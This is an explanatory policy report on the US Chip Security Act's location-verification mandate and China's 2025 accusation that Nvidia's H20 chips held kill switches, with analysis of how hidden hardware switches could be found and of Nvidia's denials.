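Supporters present the bill as a way to carry out White House policy. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), Huizenga says it directly supports the recommendations of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House select committee on China, adds that it advances the plan "by implementing location verification".

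The plan, which the White House published in July 2025, is more cautious than that. It recommends that Commerce and two White House offices work with industry to explore using new and existing location verification features to make sure that advanced AI chips are not in countries of concern. This supports the general idea behind the bill, but an agency could explore a technology without requiring anyone to use it. The passage does not propose disabling chips found in the wrong place.

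The administration was more involved in the bill than the plan alone suggests. Huizenga credits it with technical assistance and industry with feedback. Providing that help doesn't mean the administration endorses every clause, and it has loosened some controls on chip sales to China while Congress has tried to tighten them.

### The case for a mandate

Supporters mainly want to stop smuggling. Brian Mast, the committee's chairman, argued that the United States needs confidence that any advanced chips it exports will not end up with the Chinese military. The smuggling is hardly in dispute now, since Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged it at a Senate hearing on December 3, 2026.

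Knowing that a chip has gone missing could help investigators find the people responsible, even though it does not bring the chip back. The original bill listed identifying "smuggling intermediaries" among its aims. A dealer who lost one shipment could then have trouble buying another. This would probably work best against companies that need a steady supply and have a reputation to protect, and less well against a shell company set up for a single purchase.

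The mandate's effectiveness also depends on the mechanism chosen. Rehman points out that "periodic" inspections need not be random. A company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment in advance, or perhaps bring borrowed chips back in time for the count. Random or short-notice visits would make this harder, and nuclear inspectors already use them alongside scheduled ones. Pings can be much more frequent than visits, but an owner who extracted a chip's key could fake the replies. Using both pings and visits would be more reliable than using either alone, though the bill would accept just one.

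The second argument for the bill is that better security would allow more exports. Cotton said that stronger security measures would let the United States continue to widen access to its technology without compromising national security. The bill's opening section includes the hope that trusted partners could receive larger shipments with less paperwork. A government that now refuses a sale because the chips might be moved elsewhere could approve it if it could check where they were.

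The bill does not guarantee looser export controls in return for accepting the checks. In the original version, Commerce would have to make recommendations about loosening the controls each year for three years, but nobody would have to follow them. The July draft added that license processing might be faster, but only for chips with enhanced mechanisms. Buyers would accept the checks first and might get the benefits later, so the smuggling argument seems the stronger of the two.

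### The case against a mandate

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes the association calling the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

The claim that the rules are infeasible is hard to defend. The committee's version requires only techniques that are feasible when the bill becomes law, and an exporter might comply through inspections, which are an old method. Foster also says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could implement the measures, and Ansari's survey found no scientific obstacle to timing-based checks.

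The association's "untested" objection is stronger. A technique can work for a few thousand chips and still produce too many false alarms across a worldwide market. Under the committee's reporting rule, someone might have to investigate each chip that failed to respond. The burden is uncertain because the bill's phrase "to the maximum extent practicable" could justify a demanding system or a very light one. A trial on a limited number of exported chips would do more to settle the question of feasibility than further argument, and the one-year deadline leaves time for a short trial.

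Another objection, raised by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, an American policy group, is that mandatory mechanisms could introduce new vulnerabilities. A chip that must answer messages from outside needs software to receive and process them, and a mistake in that software could let an attacker in. The attacker would not need the chip to have a kill switch, just as the intruder at Viasat needed only ordinary management commands.

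The drafters seem to have taken the objection seriously. The original bill ordered Commerce to examine whether the further mechanisms would create new vulnerabilities, but did not order this for the location check that exporters would need within 180 days. The July draft directed Commerce to prioritize reducing cybersecurity risk when it required enhanced mechanisms, and the clause on kill switches also covered anything that would undermine a chip's cybersecurity. Allowing audits is probably a more effective safeguard, because an audit adds no software. A company that considered pings too dangerous could ask Commerce to accept inspections instead, but Commerce would decide whether to allow it.

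All three versions would let Commerce keep a record of where exported chips are and who uses them. Rehman would make that record compulsory, because it could help enforce export controls now and verify an international agreement later. But the record would also be valuable to a spy or saboteur, because it would show the locations of the world's large AI data centers outside the United States. Commerce would have to protect it about as carefully as a certifier protects its signing keys.

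Opponents could also argue that checks will drive buyers toward foreign chips without them. To address this, the July draft would have Commerce compare American and foreign chips each year and allow it to apply US export controls to certain chips made abroad with American technology. If that failed, Commerce could waive the bill's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.

An amendment could not easily remove a buyer's suspicion, because even a customer who trusted the current mechanism would have to consider what a future Congress might add. China cited US proposals of this kind when it questioned Nvidia about the H20, even though no law required the features. An explicit ban on kill switches would help somewhat, but an independent inspection of the firmware would help more, because without one nobody outside the company would notice a hidden function that broke the ban.

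### Where the bill stands

The Chip Security Act had not become law by early December 2026. The House had not passed it as a separate bill when The Lobby News last recorded its progress. Supporters have since focused on attaching it to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. Congress has passed an NDAA every year for more than half a century, so this is one of the surest ways to get a measure enacted.

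In June 2026, Huizenga drafted an amendment that contained Chip Security Act provisions. The text published by the U.S. House of Representatives keeps the one-year deadline and the committee version's requirement that Commerce consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. In July, three chip bills were set to enter the Senate's defense bill through a manager's amendment, a package of changes from the lawmakers in charge of a bill. Rocco welcomed this on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Senate NDAA Takes Major Step to Strengthen AI Chip Export Controls*, which describes the Chip Security Act as requiring mechanisms to detect smuggling.

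China's embassy in Washington objected to all three bills. Its spokesperson accused the United States of politicizing trade and warned against "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House advanced its own defense bill, H.R. 8800, on July 22 (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*).

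The outcome remained open through the autumn. On November 10, Reuters' *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) still listed the three measures for possible inclusion. The decisive step came on December 3, when Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time Scott had signaled support.

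According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the bills and expected to release the full defense package within days. Besides the Chip Security Act, it would contain the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act, which restricts chipmaking equipment. Both chambers would still have to pass the final text, and the president would have to sign it. The bills could also still be removed despite the leaders' agreement. In 2025, Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to remove another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, from that year's defense bill.

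Under the version of the Chip Security Act in the package, Faisal says, Commerce would have to make exporters of advanced AI chips use "location tracking or inventory monitoring". The "or" suggests exporters could still comply without changing the chips, and neither option would disable them. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who backs all three bills, also described the aim as tagging chips to find out which country they go to.

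A summary is not enough to determine what Commerce might require later, because that depends on whether the final text keeps the July draft's clause on kill switches and geofencing, and on how much freedom it gives Commerce to add enhanced mechanisms. If the final text grants that freedom and omits the clause, a future Commerce secretary could try to require an off-switch by around 2030 without returning to Congress.

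## What did China accuse Nvidia of, and could a hidden kill switch be found?

On July 31, 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) accused Nvidia of selling a chip, the H20, with backdoor risks, citing technology that could track chips and shut them down remotely. The CAC published no evidence that any H20 contained such technology. A skilled owner could have found some kinds of hidden kill switch, but no practical examination could have shown that a chip had none.

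### The summons

The CAC's public statement was a few sentences long. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), it said that serious security issues in Nvidia's chips had come to light. It also said that US lawmakers wanted tracking functions on exported chips, and that American AI experts, whom it did not name, had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking and "remote shutdown" were "already mature". The CAC required Nvidia to explain the risk of vulnerabilities and backdoors in the H20s sold to China and to submit supporting materials, but did not specify what materials would be enough.

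News outlets differed on how strong the accusation was. The English report from the state news agency Xinhua, *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), said only that the chips were "alleged to pose" serious risks. *CX Briefing* (2025), from the business news service Caixin, reported that the CAC asserted that the H20 had a backdoor vulnerability because of tracking and shutdown technologies "built into the chip".

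The H20 is a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia designed to comply with US export controls. The Trump administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and lifted the block about two weeks before the summons, Tang (2025) reported for the Associated Press in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*. Huang had announced the reversal while visiting Beijing. Two days before the summons, news broke that Nvidia had ordered another 300,000 H20s, worth about $3.6 billion, according to Asia Times. American and Chinese trade negotiators were meeting in Sweden at the time.

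The CAC invoked China's Cybersecurity Law, Data Security Law and Personal Information Protection Law. Geopolitechs identifies a provision in each that lets officials summon a company for a talk, or *yuetan*, when they find a significant security risk. The company must then correct the problem, but the summons is not normally a penalty. Experts cited in TMTPost's *Nvidia Denies Backdoors in H20 AI Chips* described the meeting as an early supervisory step, not a formal investigation. The three provisions fit a chip seller only loosely, since they concern companies that operate networks or process data, and Nvidia's customers run the chips.

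Another article of the Cybersecurity Law covers suppliers that fail to fix or disclose flaws in their products. The maximum fine for a company under that article is 500,000 yuan (about $70,000), whereas Nvidia's revenue in China was $17 billion in its previous financial year.

The greater threat was a cybersecurity review, a separate procedure that the CAC had not begun. The CAC had opened one into the American memory-chip maker Micron on March 31, 2023, and announced seven weeks later that Micron had failed. Some operators of "critical information infrastructure", a category that is mainly government agencies and state-owned companies, then had to remove Micron's products. Many private companies also became wary of Micron.

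### Three claims in one accusation

The CAC did not name its American experts, and the German technology site heise called their identity questionable in *"Sophisticated" backdoors* (2025). The CAC's most likely source is Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), published that May. In it, Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said the technology to track chips after sale was readily available and that Nvidia's chips already contained much of it. Independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed.

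Chinese state media later pointed to the same people. CGTN's *Nvidia summoned by China's cyberspace watchdog over security risks* (2025) puts Foster's remark directly after the CAC's reference to experts. On August 10, Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, named Foster and cited CNAS's 2024 report. So the "experts" were probably Foster, the people Reuters interviewed and perhaps CNAS's researchers.

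Their statements support only part of the CAC's accusation, which was that the technology is mature, that someone could add it to an H20, and that the H20 already has it.

The evidence that the technology is ready is good for tracking and weak for remote shutdown. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. Foster's remark about available technology also concerned tracking. Reuters described his other idea, stopping unlicensed chips from starting, as more complex, and Foster said only that it was time to begin discussing how to do it. CNAS found many of the necessary features on leading AI chips, but its *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024) adds that current chips had "some components of this architecture, but not all", and estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to close the gaps securely. Yuyuan Tantian quoted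 the finding about existing features but left out the estimate.

That estimate is for a lock that can resist an owner who knows about it and wants to remove it. A secret switch would be easier to build because it would only have to go unnoticed until someone used it. The published designs are immature, but that does not rule out a cruder hidden switch.

The claim that someone could add a kill switch is well founded. Yuyuan Tantian's *How the United States Installs 'Backdoors' in Chips* (2025) describes several ways to do it. A circuit in the chip's power management could cut the power or set an unstable voltage after a certain running time or at a certain temperature. The startup firmware could check for a location or an authorization and halt startup if the check failed. An update to Nvidia's CUDA software could activate a hidden function. A specialist at the Chinese security company Qianxin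 told Yuyuan Tantian that adding a hardware switch during production would be fairly easy but expensive, and that software, alone or with hardware, would be more flexible.

American researchers have openly made similar proposals. CNAS suggested using firmware updates to put an early form of operating license on exported chips, especially those going to places where smuggling is a high risk. It opposed secret backdoors, but that might not reassure a Chinese buyer. Still, a maker could add such controls to almost any complex processor it updates, so the possibility is not evidence about the H20 in particular.

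The CAC published no evidence for the third claim, that the H20 already has a kill switch. Its statement mentioned no test, no firmware version and no case of an H20 shutting down. Yuyuan Tantian described what a hidden circuit could do and concluded that the H20 was unsafe, without reporting that anyone had examined the chip. The dates also make an advanced lock unlikely. If Nvidia had started work on CNAS's design the day the report appeared in January 2024, it would have been ready in July 2025 by the fastest estimate, after Chinese companies had bought H20s.

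### From a summons to a buying guide

The day after the summons, a commentary titled "Nvidia, how can I trust you?" demanded "convincing security proofs" (Reuters, *China state media says Nvidia must provide 'security proofs' to regain trust*, 2025). Meng Fanzhe, a young editor, wrote it for the commentary account that *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, runs on the messaging app WeChat. It came with a video and a chatty sign-off. The commentary never appeared in the printed paper, as China Media Project pointed out, although news outlets around the world attributed it to *People's Daily*. China Media Project considers it an attempt to make Nvidia uncomfortable, with less authority than a formal commentary that speaks for the leadership.

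Nine days later, Yuyuan Tantian's article gave buyers reasons to avoid the H20 that were unrelated to backdoors. It put the chip's computing power at about 20% of the H100's and its energy efficiency at 0.37 trillion operations per second per watt, below a Chinese energy-saving standard of 0.5. It concluded that consumers could choose not to buy the chip.

The government was giving companies similar advice in private. Bloomberg's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025), published on August 12, reported that authorities had spent several weeks sending notices that discouraged use of the H20. They advised most strongly against using it for government and national security work, by either state-owned or private companies.

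In September, China's market regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken conditions attached to its purchase of Mellanox, a networking company. The antitrust case began in December 2024 and had no connection to backdoors. The announcement came while China and the United States were holding trade talks (Chan, 2025, *Nvidia violated antimonopoly laws, China says*).

In January 2026, news reports said that China had approved purchases of the H200, a more powerful Nvidia chip from the same generation as the H20. The approval would be hard to explain if the CAC had found a kill switch in the H20 and expected the H200 to have it too. But officials might still have been worried, and accepted the risk for internet companies while keeping Nvidia's chips out of government systems.

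### Security concern or bargaining?

The security concern had a real basis, since members of Congress had proposed mandatory location checks and, a week before the summons, the White House had recommended exploring them. *China's Nvidia pushback is only just beginning*, a Reuters Breakingviews column published in The Daily Star, concludes that this recommendation prompted the CAC to act. Five days after the summons, a senior US official confirmed discussion of "software or physical changes" to chips for better tracking, according to Bloomberg's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

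China's Ministry of State Security had also warned on July 21 that foreign chips might contain deliberate backdoors, and suggested that people in sensitive posts use domestic ones. The United States had acted on comparable fears when it restricted equipment from China's Huawei in 2019. A government can decide that a foreign supplier is too risky for its ministries without finding a backdoor.

But security concerns do not easily explain the timing. Chinese companies already had H20s when the Chip Security Act appeared in May, yet the CAC summoned Nvidia only after sales could resume. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) points out that the summons also closely followed the trade talks. Still, the CAC may have seen little urgency while the US ban was stopping new purchases.

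China also had commercial reasons to discourage the H20. US officials had said publicly that selling it would slow Huawei's growth in AI chips. American supporters of such sales hoped they would keep Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack", but Just Security's *Selling AI Chips Won't Keep China Hooked on U.S. Technology* disputes that they would. A *Financial Times* headline of August 21, listed by the Hoover Institution (2025), attributed China's turn against the chip to "insulting" remarks by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

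Both explanations can be true. The American proposals gave the CAC a legitimate question. Bargaining and support for Chinese chipmakers better explain why it asked so publicly, at that moment and without evidence, and why state media added complaints about energy use. A summons suited these aims because officials could easily drop the matter, whereas a failed cybersecurity review would have been harder to reverse.

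### What could set off a hidden switch?

China accused Nvidia of putting backdoors into its chips (Schneier, 2025). Such backdoors are possible, but an owner can rule out some versions of a kill switch without opening a chip. A kill switch needs a trigger, and the owner's chance of discovering the switch depends on the kind of trigger.

A dead-man's switch is the easiest kind of kill switch to rule out, because an owner can disconnect a group of chips from every outside network and keep running them. If the chips run for 90 days, they do not depend on approvals that expire sooner. The expiring licenses in the published off-switch designs would therefore be hard to hide from an owner who kept some chips offline.

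Timers are harder to find because the owner has to wait for them to run out. Yuyuan Tantian's simplest example is a chip that shuts down after 500 hours of use, which is less than 21 days of continuous running. Companies that had bought H20s before the April ban would probably have noticed such a shutdown. A timer set for three years would outlast most tests. The owner could set the computer's clock forward, but this would not trigger a timer that counted the chip's own processing cycles.

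A kill switch triggered by a stop signal could remain hidden indefinitely because the chip would behave normally until the signal came. Isolating the data center would block a signal sent over the internet, but not one inside a software update that the owner installed. To be safe from a remote stop, an H20 owner could therefore isolate the machines and stop updating them, but would miss security fixes and new CUDA features.

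### Locked trains in Poland

Examining a device's software can reveal triggers that have not yet gone off. Analysts copy the code from the device, translate it into a readable form and look for conditions that lead to a shutdown. Hackers used this method to find undisclosed locks in Polish passenger trains made by Newag.

The trains had stopped working while an independent workshop, SPS, was servicing them. *Breaking "DRM" in Polish trains*, a talk by MrTick, q3k and Redford, describes trains that refused to move a few days after reaching an "unauthorized" service company. Newag blamed a "safety system", but 20,000 pages of instructions did not mention one, according to BadCyber's *Dieselgate, but for trains*. With six trains missing from the timetable and contract penalties growing, someone at SPS searched online for "Polish hackers" and found a group called Dragon Sector.

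The group had a week before the operator would send the trains back to Newag. It compared code from working trains with code from stuck ones. According to Gizmodo, the group found that a train could lock itself when it reached certain coordinates or stood still for ten days, and one was set to lock every year on December 21. To lock a train, the computer changed a few bits in its memory, which disabled the throttle. Of the 30 trains the group analyzed, 24 had locks.

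Newag denied the accusations, as PC Gamer noted. It also sued SPS and the hackers for copyright infringement, demanding almost six million złotys (about €1.4 million). *Newag admits* (rysiek, 2024) reports that the company acknowledged in the lawsuit that the hackers had not modified the trains' software, which makes it hard to argue that the hackers planted the locks. In a later talk, q3k counted six official investigations, two of them criminal, and new cases from other train operators.

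The case shows that a complex machine can be delivered and used every day with hidden locks, including location-based ones, without its owner knowing. It also suggests that the risk to a manufacturer's reputation is not a complete safeguard against them.

Dragon Sector had advantages that someone examining an H20 would lack. The locks had already stopped trains, so the hackers knew there was something to find. They could also read the code and compare working trains with stuck ones. If every H20 contained the same dormant switch, comparing H20s with one another would not reveal it. Comparing them with the H100, which Nvidia sold elsewhere, would work better. A switch meant only for China might show up as an unexplained difference, though analysts would have to separate it from the changes Nvidia made to weaken the chip.

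Reading the code could also be difficult. Wang Xinxi, a Chinese technology columnist quoted by Asia Times, claims that Nvidia's chips have private areas of encrypted data, where a backdoor could be hidden. Secure boot would not help the owner, since it only confirms that Nvidia approved the firmware and doesn't show what the firmware does.

### Network monitoring and chip imaging

Monitoring a machine's network traffic takes less work than analyzing its firmware. The owner places a separate device between the server and the internet to record every connection. This could reveal regular location reports or requests for approval, even if encryption hid their contents. It would miss a switch that only waited for a signal, or one triggered by a timer, which would produce no traffic.

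Chip imaging can in principle find circuits that firmware analysis would miss. A laboratory grinds the chip away layer by layer, photographs each layer with an electron microscope and uses software to reconstruct the wiring. This destroys the chip. The main difficulty is recognizing a small suspicious circuit among billions of ordinary ones. One of Petrie's proposed security blocks would use at most one in every two million of an H100's transistors, and a simple timer would need far fewer.

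Nvidia's design files would give the laboratory something to compare the images with. Without them, it could still compare chips with one another to find a switch that only some of them contained. Asia Times cites a warning from Zhou Hongyi, the chairman of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, that someone could tamper with chips during manufacturing, packaging or testing. Such tampering might affect only certain batches. If a fraction *f* of the chips has been altered and the laboratory examines *n* of them at random, the chance of picking at least one altered chip is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. At $12,000 per chip, the average implied by Nvidia's reported order, the chips alone would cost:

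| Share of chips with the switch | Chips needed for a 95% chance of picking one | Cost of the chips |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1 | $12,000 |
| 10% | 29 | $348,000 |
| 1% | 299 | $3.6 million |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | $35.9 million |

A government could afford any of these samples. But the calculation assumes the laboratory would recognize the switch in any chip that had one, and that nobody steered altered chips to a few customers. Some alterations, such as a change to the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, might not show in pictures of the wiring.

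The flexible-guarantee project's *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) proposed open-source security components, which would make inspection easier by giving everyone a reference design. Inspectors would still have to confirm that the factory built what the design specifies. If only the security processor were open-source, a hidden switch could still be in the closed accelerator beside it or in the power supply circuits.

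### What a clean result is worth

If these examinations found nothing, the owner would have some reason to worry less, but how much depends on how likely they were to find a switch that was there. Suppose an owner thinks there is a 10% chance that a chip has a kill switch, and has a test that would detect it with probability *d* and never gives a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the chip has a switch is

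0.1 × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − 0.1 × *d*).

If a test that would catch 90% of switches finds none, the owner's estimate of the chance that the chip contains one falls from 10% to 1.1%. With a test that would catch half, the estimate falls to 5.3%, and with one that would catch only 5%, it falls to 9.5%. Nobody knows *d*, the chance that a test would catch a switch, when the switch is dormant and the chip's circuitry is undisclosed.

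Trying possible triggers would not work either. If the switch responds only to one secret 128-bit number, a tester trying a billion numbers a second would need about 10^22 years to try them all. If the switch required a valid digital signature, guessing one would be just as impractical.

Nvidia could therefore never fully meet the commentary's demand for "convincing security proofs". It could have offered source code, design files and access for inspectors, which would have raised *d*. China could have proved its accusation more easily, by showing independent witnesses a single H20 that shut down after receiving a particular message. Neither the CAC's statement nor Yuyuan Tantian's article included such a demonstration.

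### A suspicion that lasted 26 years

US standards for elliptic-curve cryptography were under similar suspicion for much longer. In 2000, NIST published a set of curves for digital signatures, including P-256, which now helps secure much of the web. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the unexplained numbers, called seeds, that determined part of each curve's equation.

The standard put each seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input in a way that nobody can practically reverse. This would have prevented the NSA from choosing a weak curve and working backward to a seed. But the NSA could still have tried many seeds until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. Cook (2026) explains in *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* that this suspicion was reasonable because the NSA put a backdoor in another standard, a random number generator called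 Dual_EC_DRBG.

According to a popular story, NSA mathematician Jerry Solinas made the seeds from a joke asking for a pay raise. Schneier's *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* reported that Solinas died in early 2023 and that cryptographers offered $12,000 that year to anyone who could recover the original phrases.

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a more mundane explanation, which *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (Anthropic, 2026) summarizes as "It's just timestamps". *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) explains that the seeds came from lrand48, an ordinary random number generator, which someone had started from a computer's clock. Anyone can run the generator again and get the same seeds.

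This matters because it greatly limits how many seeds the NSA could have tried. A free choice of 160-bit seed offers 2^160 possibilities, but a year has only about 31.5 million seconds, or roughly 2^25 clock readings. Suppose that one curve in a trillion had the secret weakness, and that each clock reading led to one curve. Someone who tried every second of a year would have had about a 1 in 32,000 chance of finding a weak one. A more common weakness would still have been within reach, so the discovery makes a backdoor much less plausible without excluding it. Owen notes that one seed for another family of curves is still unexplained, as is the reason the NSA skipped some usable candidates. (The warnings about elliptic curves in December 2026 are a separate matter, since they followed newly discovered attacks.)

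Most researchers already trusted the curves by then, according to Anthropic, but years without a known backdoor had not ended the speculation. The new evidence was stronger because it showed how the seeds were made, and anyone could check it.

Nvidia could offer something similar for firmware through a reproducible build. It would publish the source code, and anyone could compile it and check that the result matched their chip's firmware bit for bit. The buyer would still have to trust the silicon, because nobody outside the factory can make another H20 to compare with their own.

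## What did Nvidia deny, and how does its later conduct compare?

Nvidia denied that its chips contain backdoors, kill switches or spyware, and nothing it is known to have done since contradicts that. It also argued at the time that monitoring features should be optional and under the user's control, and its later conduct fits less well with that principle. In November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to run software that estimates where their chips are but cannot stop the chips from working.

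### The denial of August 5, 2025

Five days after the CAC summoned Nvidia, the company responded publicly with a blog post by its chief security officer, David Reber, titled *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. The post included no source code, design files or test results. Reber did not mention China, the CAC or the H20. He addressed "pundits and policymakers" who wanted to require kill switches, mostly people in Washington. He was therefore assuring China that no kill switch existed while urging the United States not to order one.

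Reber wrote that Nvidia's GPUs "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," which combines a factual claim with a policy claim. A single chip with a kill switch would disprove the factual claim, but examining chips can't settle the policy claim. Most of the post defends the policy claim. The factual claim rests on Nvidia's word and its obvious commercial interest in not being caught. Reber wrote that product security requires "independent validation", but he named nobody outside the company who had validated the H20.

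Reber's objection can also be read as applying only to secret switches, because he described controls that could disable GPUs "without user knowledge and consent". Someone who bought a chip with an expiring license, and read about it in the contract, would know about the control and would have consented to the arrangement, though probably not to any particular refusal.

Elsewhere in the post, he dropped the qualification. He compared a kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake. Most drivers would object to that even if the dealer had told them. He also wrote in a heading that "hard-coded, single-point controls" are always a bad idea, which would rule out even a disclosed license lock built into the chip.

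Reber did not define "kill switch". If the term covers every kind of remote disablement, Nvidia's virtual-GPU software might count, because it turns off CUDA on machines that go too long without a license. But Nvidia documents that behavior, and the software is a separate product. The most sensible reading of the denial is that the chips have no built-in way for Nvidia or anyone else to disable them remotely. Reber also did not say whether the chips could reveal their location, which was the CAC's other complaint.

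### Single points of failure

Reber's strongest argument is that a kill switch creates a single point of failure, one component whose breakdown or capture could stop every chip. Disclosing the mechanism does not remove this risk. Disclosed licenses that expire are more vulnerable to server outages than a secret switch, because chips stop if the certifier stays offline for long enough, while a dormant switch does nothing if its controller's servers fail. A secret switch is more dangerous if an attacker gains control of it, because a stop signal could halt many chips within seconds, without waiting for licenses to expire.

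The word "always" is too strong. Nvidia's chips already depend on a hard-coded control, secure boot. A thief with Nvidia's signing key could produce firmware that disabled any chip whose owner installed it. Nvidia accepts this risk because letting chips run anybody's firmware would be worse. Its 2021 limits on cryptocurrency mining also restricted what owners could do with their hardware. As with secure boot, the question for a license lock is whether its benefits justify the added risk, and Reber did not attempt that comparison.

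He also cited Spectre and Meltdown, flaws in ordinary processors that became public in 2018 and let programs read data they should not have had access to. Governments and companies hurried to remove them, and Reber argued that the law requires companies to fix vulnerabilities, "not create them". This is a good argument against a secret backdoor, which is a vulnerability for the owner whatever its builder intended. A license check gives nobody access to the owner's data, but it could contain mistakes that an attacker could exploit, and that risk counts against it.

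### The Clipper Chip

Reber's historical example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip for telephones that the US government introduced in 1993. The National Security Agency designed it to protect calls from eavesdroppers while still letting the police listen with legal authorization. It did this through key escrow, which means leaving a copy of a key with a third party:

1. Each chip received a permanent 80-bit key of its own. The government split this key into two parts and gave one to NIST and the other to an office of the Treasury Department. Neither part was of any use alone.
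2. For each call, the two phones agreed on a temporary key and used it to scramble the conversation.
3. The sending chip also transmitted a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". It contained the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key, along with the chip's 32-bit identity number and a 16-bit checksum. The chip locked the whole field with another key, which all Clipper chips shared and which the authorities also had.
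4. The receiving chip recalculated the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
5. To listen in, the police read the identity number from the field, obtained both parts of the permanent key from the two agencies, and used it to recover the temporary key.

The fourth step made the Clipper Chip fail closed. If a caller left out the field to avoid surveillance, the phone at the other end would not decrypt the call.

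Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found the flaw in 1994 and described it in *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*. A 16-bit checksum has only 65,536 possible values, so about one random field in 65,536 would pass the check by luck. A caller could generate random fields and test them on their own chip until one worked. Each test took about 38 milliseconds on the prototype hardware, so the average search would take

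65,536 × 0.038 seconds ≈ 2,490 seconds ≈ 42 minutes.

The receiving chip would accept the false field and decrypt the call, but the police could not recover the temporary key from it.

Reber wrote that researchers had found flaws that "could allow malicious parties to tamper with the software". This is misleading, because the flaw Blaze discovered let users keep the encryption and escape the surveillance, but did not help an outsider listen to anyone. His result shows that a control meant to restrain a device's owner is easy to get wrong, which is a different problem from endangering the owner. The published license designs would not have this flaw, because their chips check full digital signatures, which nobody could find by trying random numbers.

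A second weakness of the Clipper scheme was its store of escrowed keys. A spy who copied both agencies' records could have listened to calls from every chip. Licensing is safer in this respect because a stolen signing key would unlock chips but not reveal what anyone was computing.

The loss of trust is the part of the Clipper story most relevant to licenses. The government announced the escrow system, although it kept the encryption method classified, and buyers still did not want the chip. Foreign customers in particular had little reason to buy a phone whose keys two US agencies held. The government had given up on the chip by about 1996. This supports Reber's argument, because it is good evidence that disclosing a control doesn't make customers accept it. But buyers in the 1990s could get free encryption software instead, while buyers of advanced AI chips have fewer alternatives.

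### Phone tracking and user control

Some supporters of kill switches point out that people already accept remote tracking and wiping on their phones. Reber replied that these are "optional software features, controlled by the user". He is right that control is the main difference. A phone's owner turns tracking on and uses it against a thief, whereas an export-control lock would let a government act against the owner. The comparison works better for theft. A cloud company might like to disable GPUs stolen from it, and Reber's argument does not rule out a lock that the company controlled. But such a lock would not stop a company from smuggling its own chips.

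If the user must always be in control, no lock that restrains the owner is acceptable, secret or disclosed, because an owner who could switch off a license check would not be bound by it. The position is coherent, but it rejects the purpose of such locks and would rule out even a perfectly reliable one.

Reber's complaint about a "permanent flaw" applies to Petrie's security blocks but not to the 2024 firmware lock, which Nvidia could fix with an update.

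| Reber's argument | Secret kill switch | Disclosed, expiring license |
|---|---|---|
| Users do not know about it or consent to it | Applies | Mostly does not apply, though a buyer with no alternative may not consent freely |
| One failure could stop every chip | Applies if someone triggers the switch, on purpose or by mistake | Applies, and a long outage at the certifier would be enough |
| Companies should not create vulnerabilities | Applies | Applies only to mistakes in the lock |
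| Researchers found flaws in the Clipper Chip | Applies as a general warning | Blaze's flaw does not carry over, but the general warning does |
| Government access destroys trust | Applies once people discover or suspect it | Applies from the start |
| Users should be in control | Applies | Applies to any lock meant to restrain the owner |
| Flaws in hardware are permanent | Applies if the switch is in the silicon | Applies if the lock is in the silicon |

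Reber's case against secret access is therefore very strong. His case against a disclosed license rests mainly on shared failures and lost trust.

### Monitoring software that also estimates location

On December 10, 2025, four months after Reber's post, Nvidia confirmed that it had built technology that could indicate which country a chip was in. It had been demonstrating the technology privately for some months, according to the Reuters report carried in The Star as *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). So Nvidia must have begun developing it soon after the denial, if not before. US prosecutors had recently charged smuggling networks linked to China with trying to export more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips illegally, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*.

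Nvidia described the product quite differently in its own announcement, as an "opt-in, customer-installed service" for watching power use, temperature and errors across a data center. It did not mention smuggling. It also repeated its denial in a slightly longer form, stating that its GPUs have no "hardware tracking technology, kill switches and backdoors." The word "hardware" matters because the new service could track chips through software.

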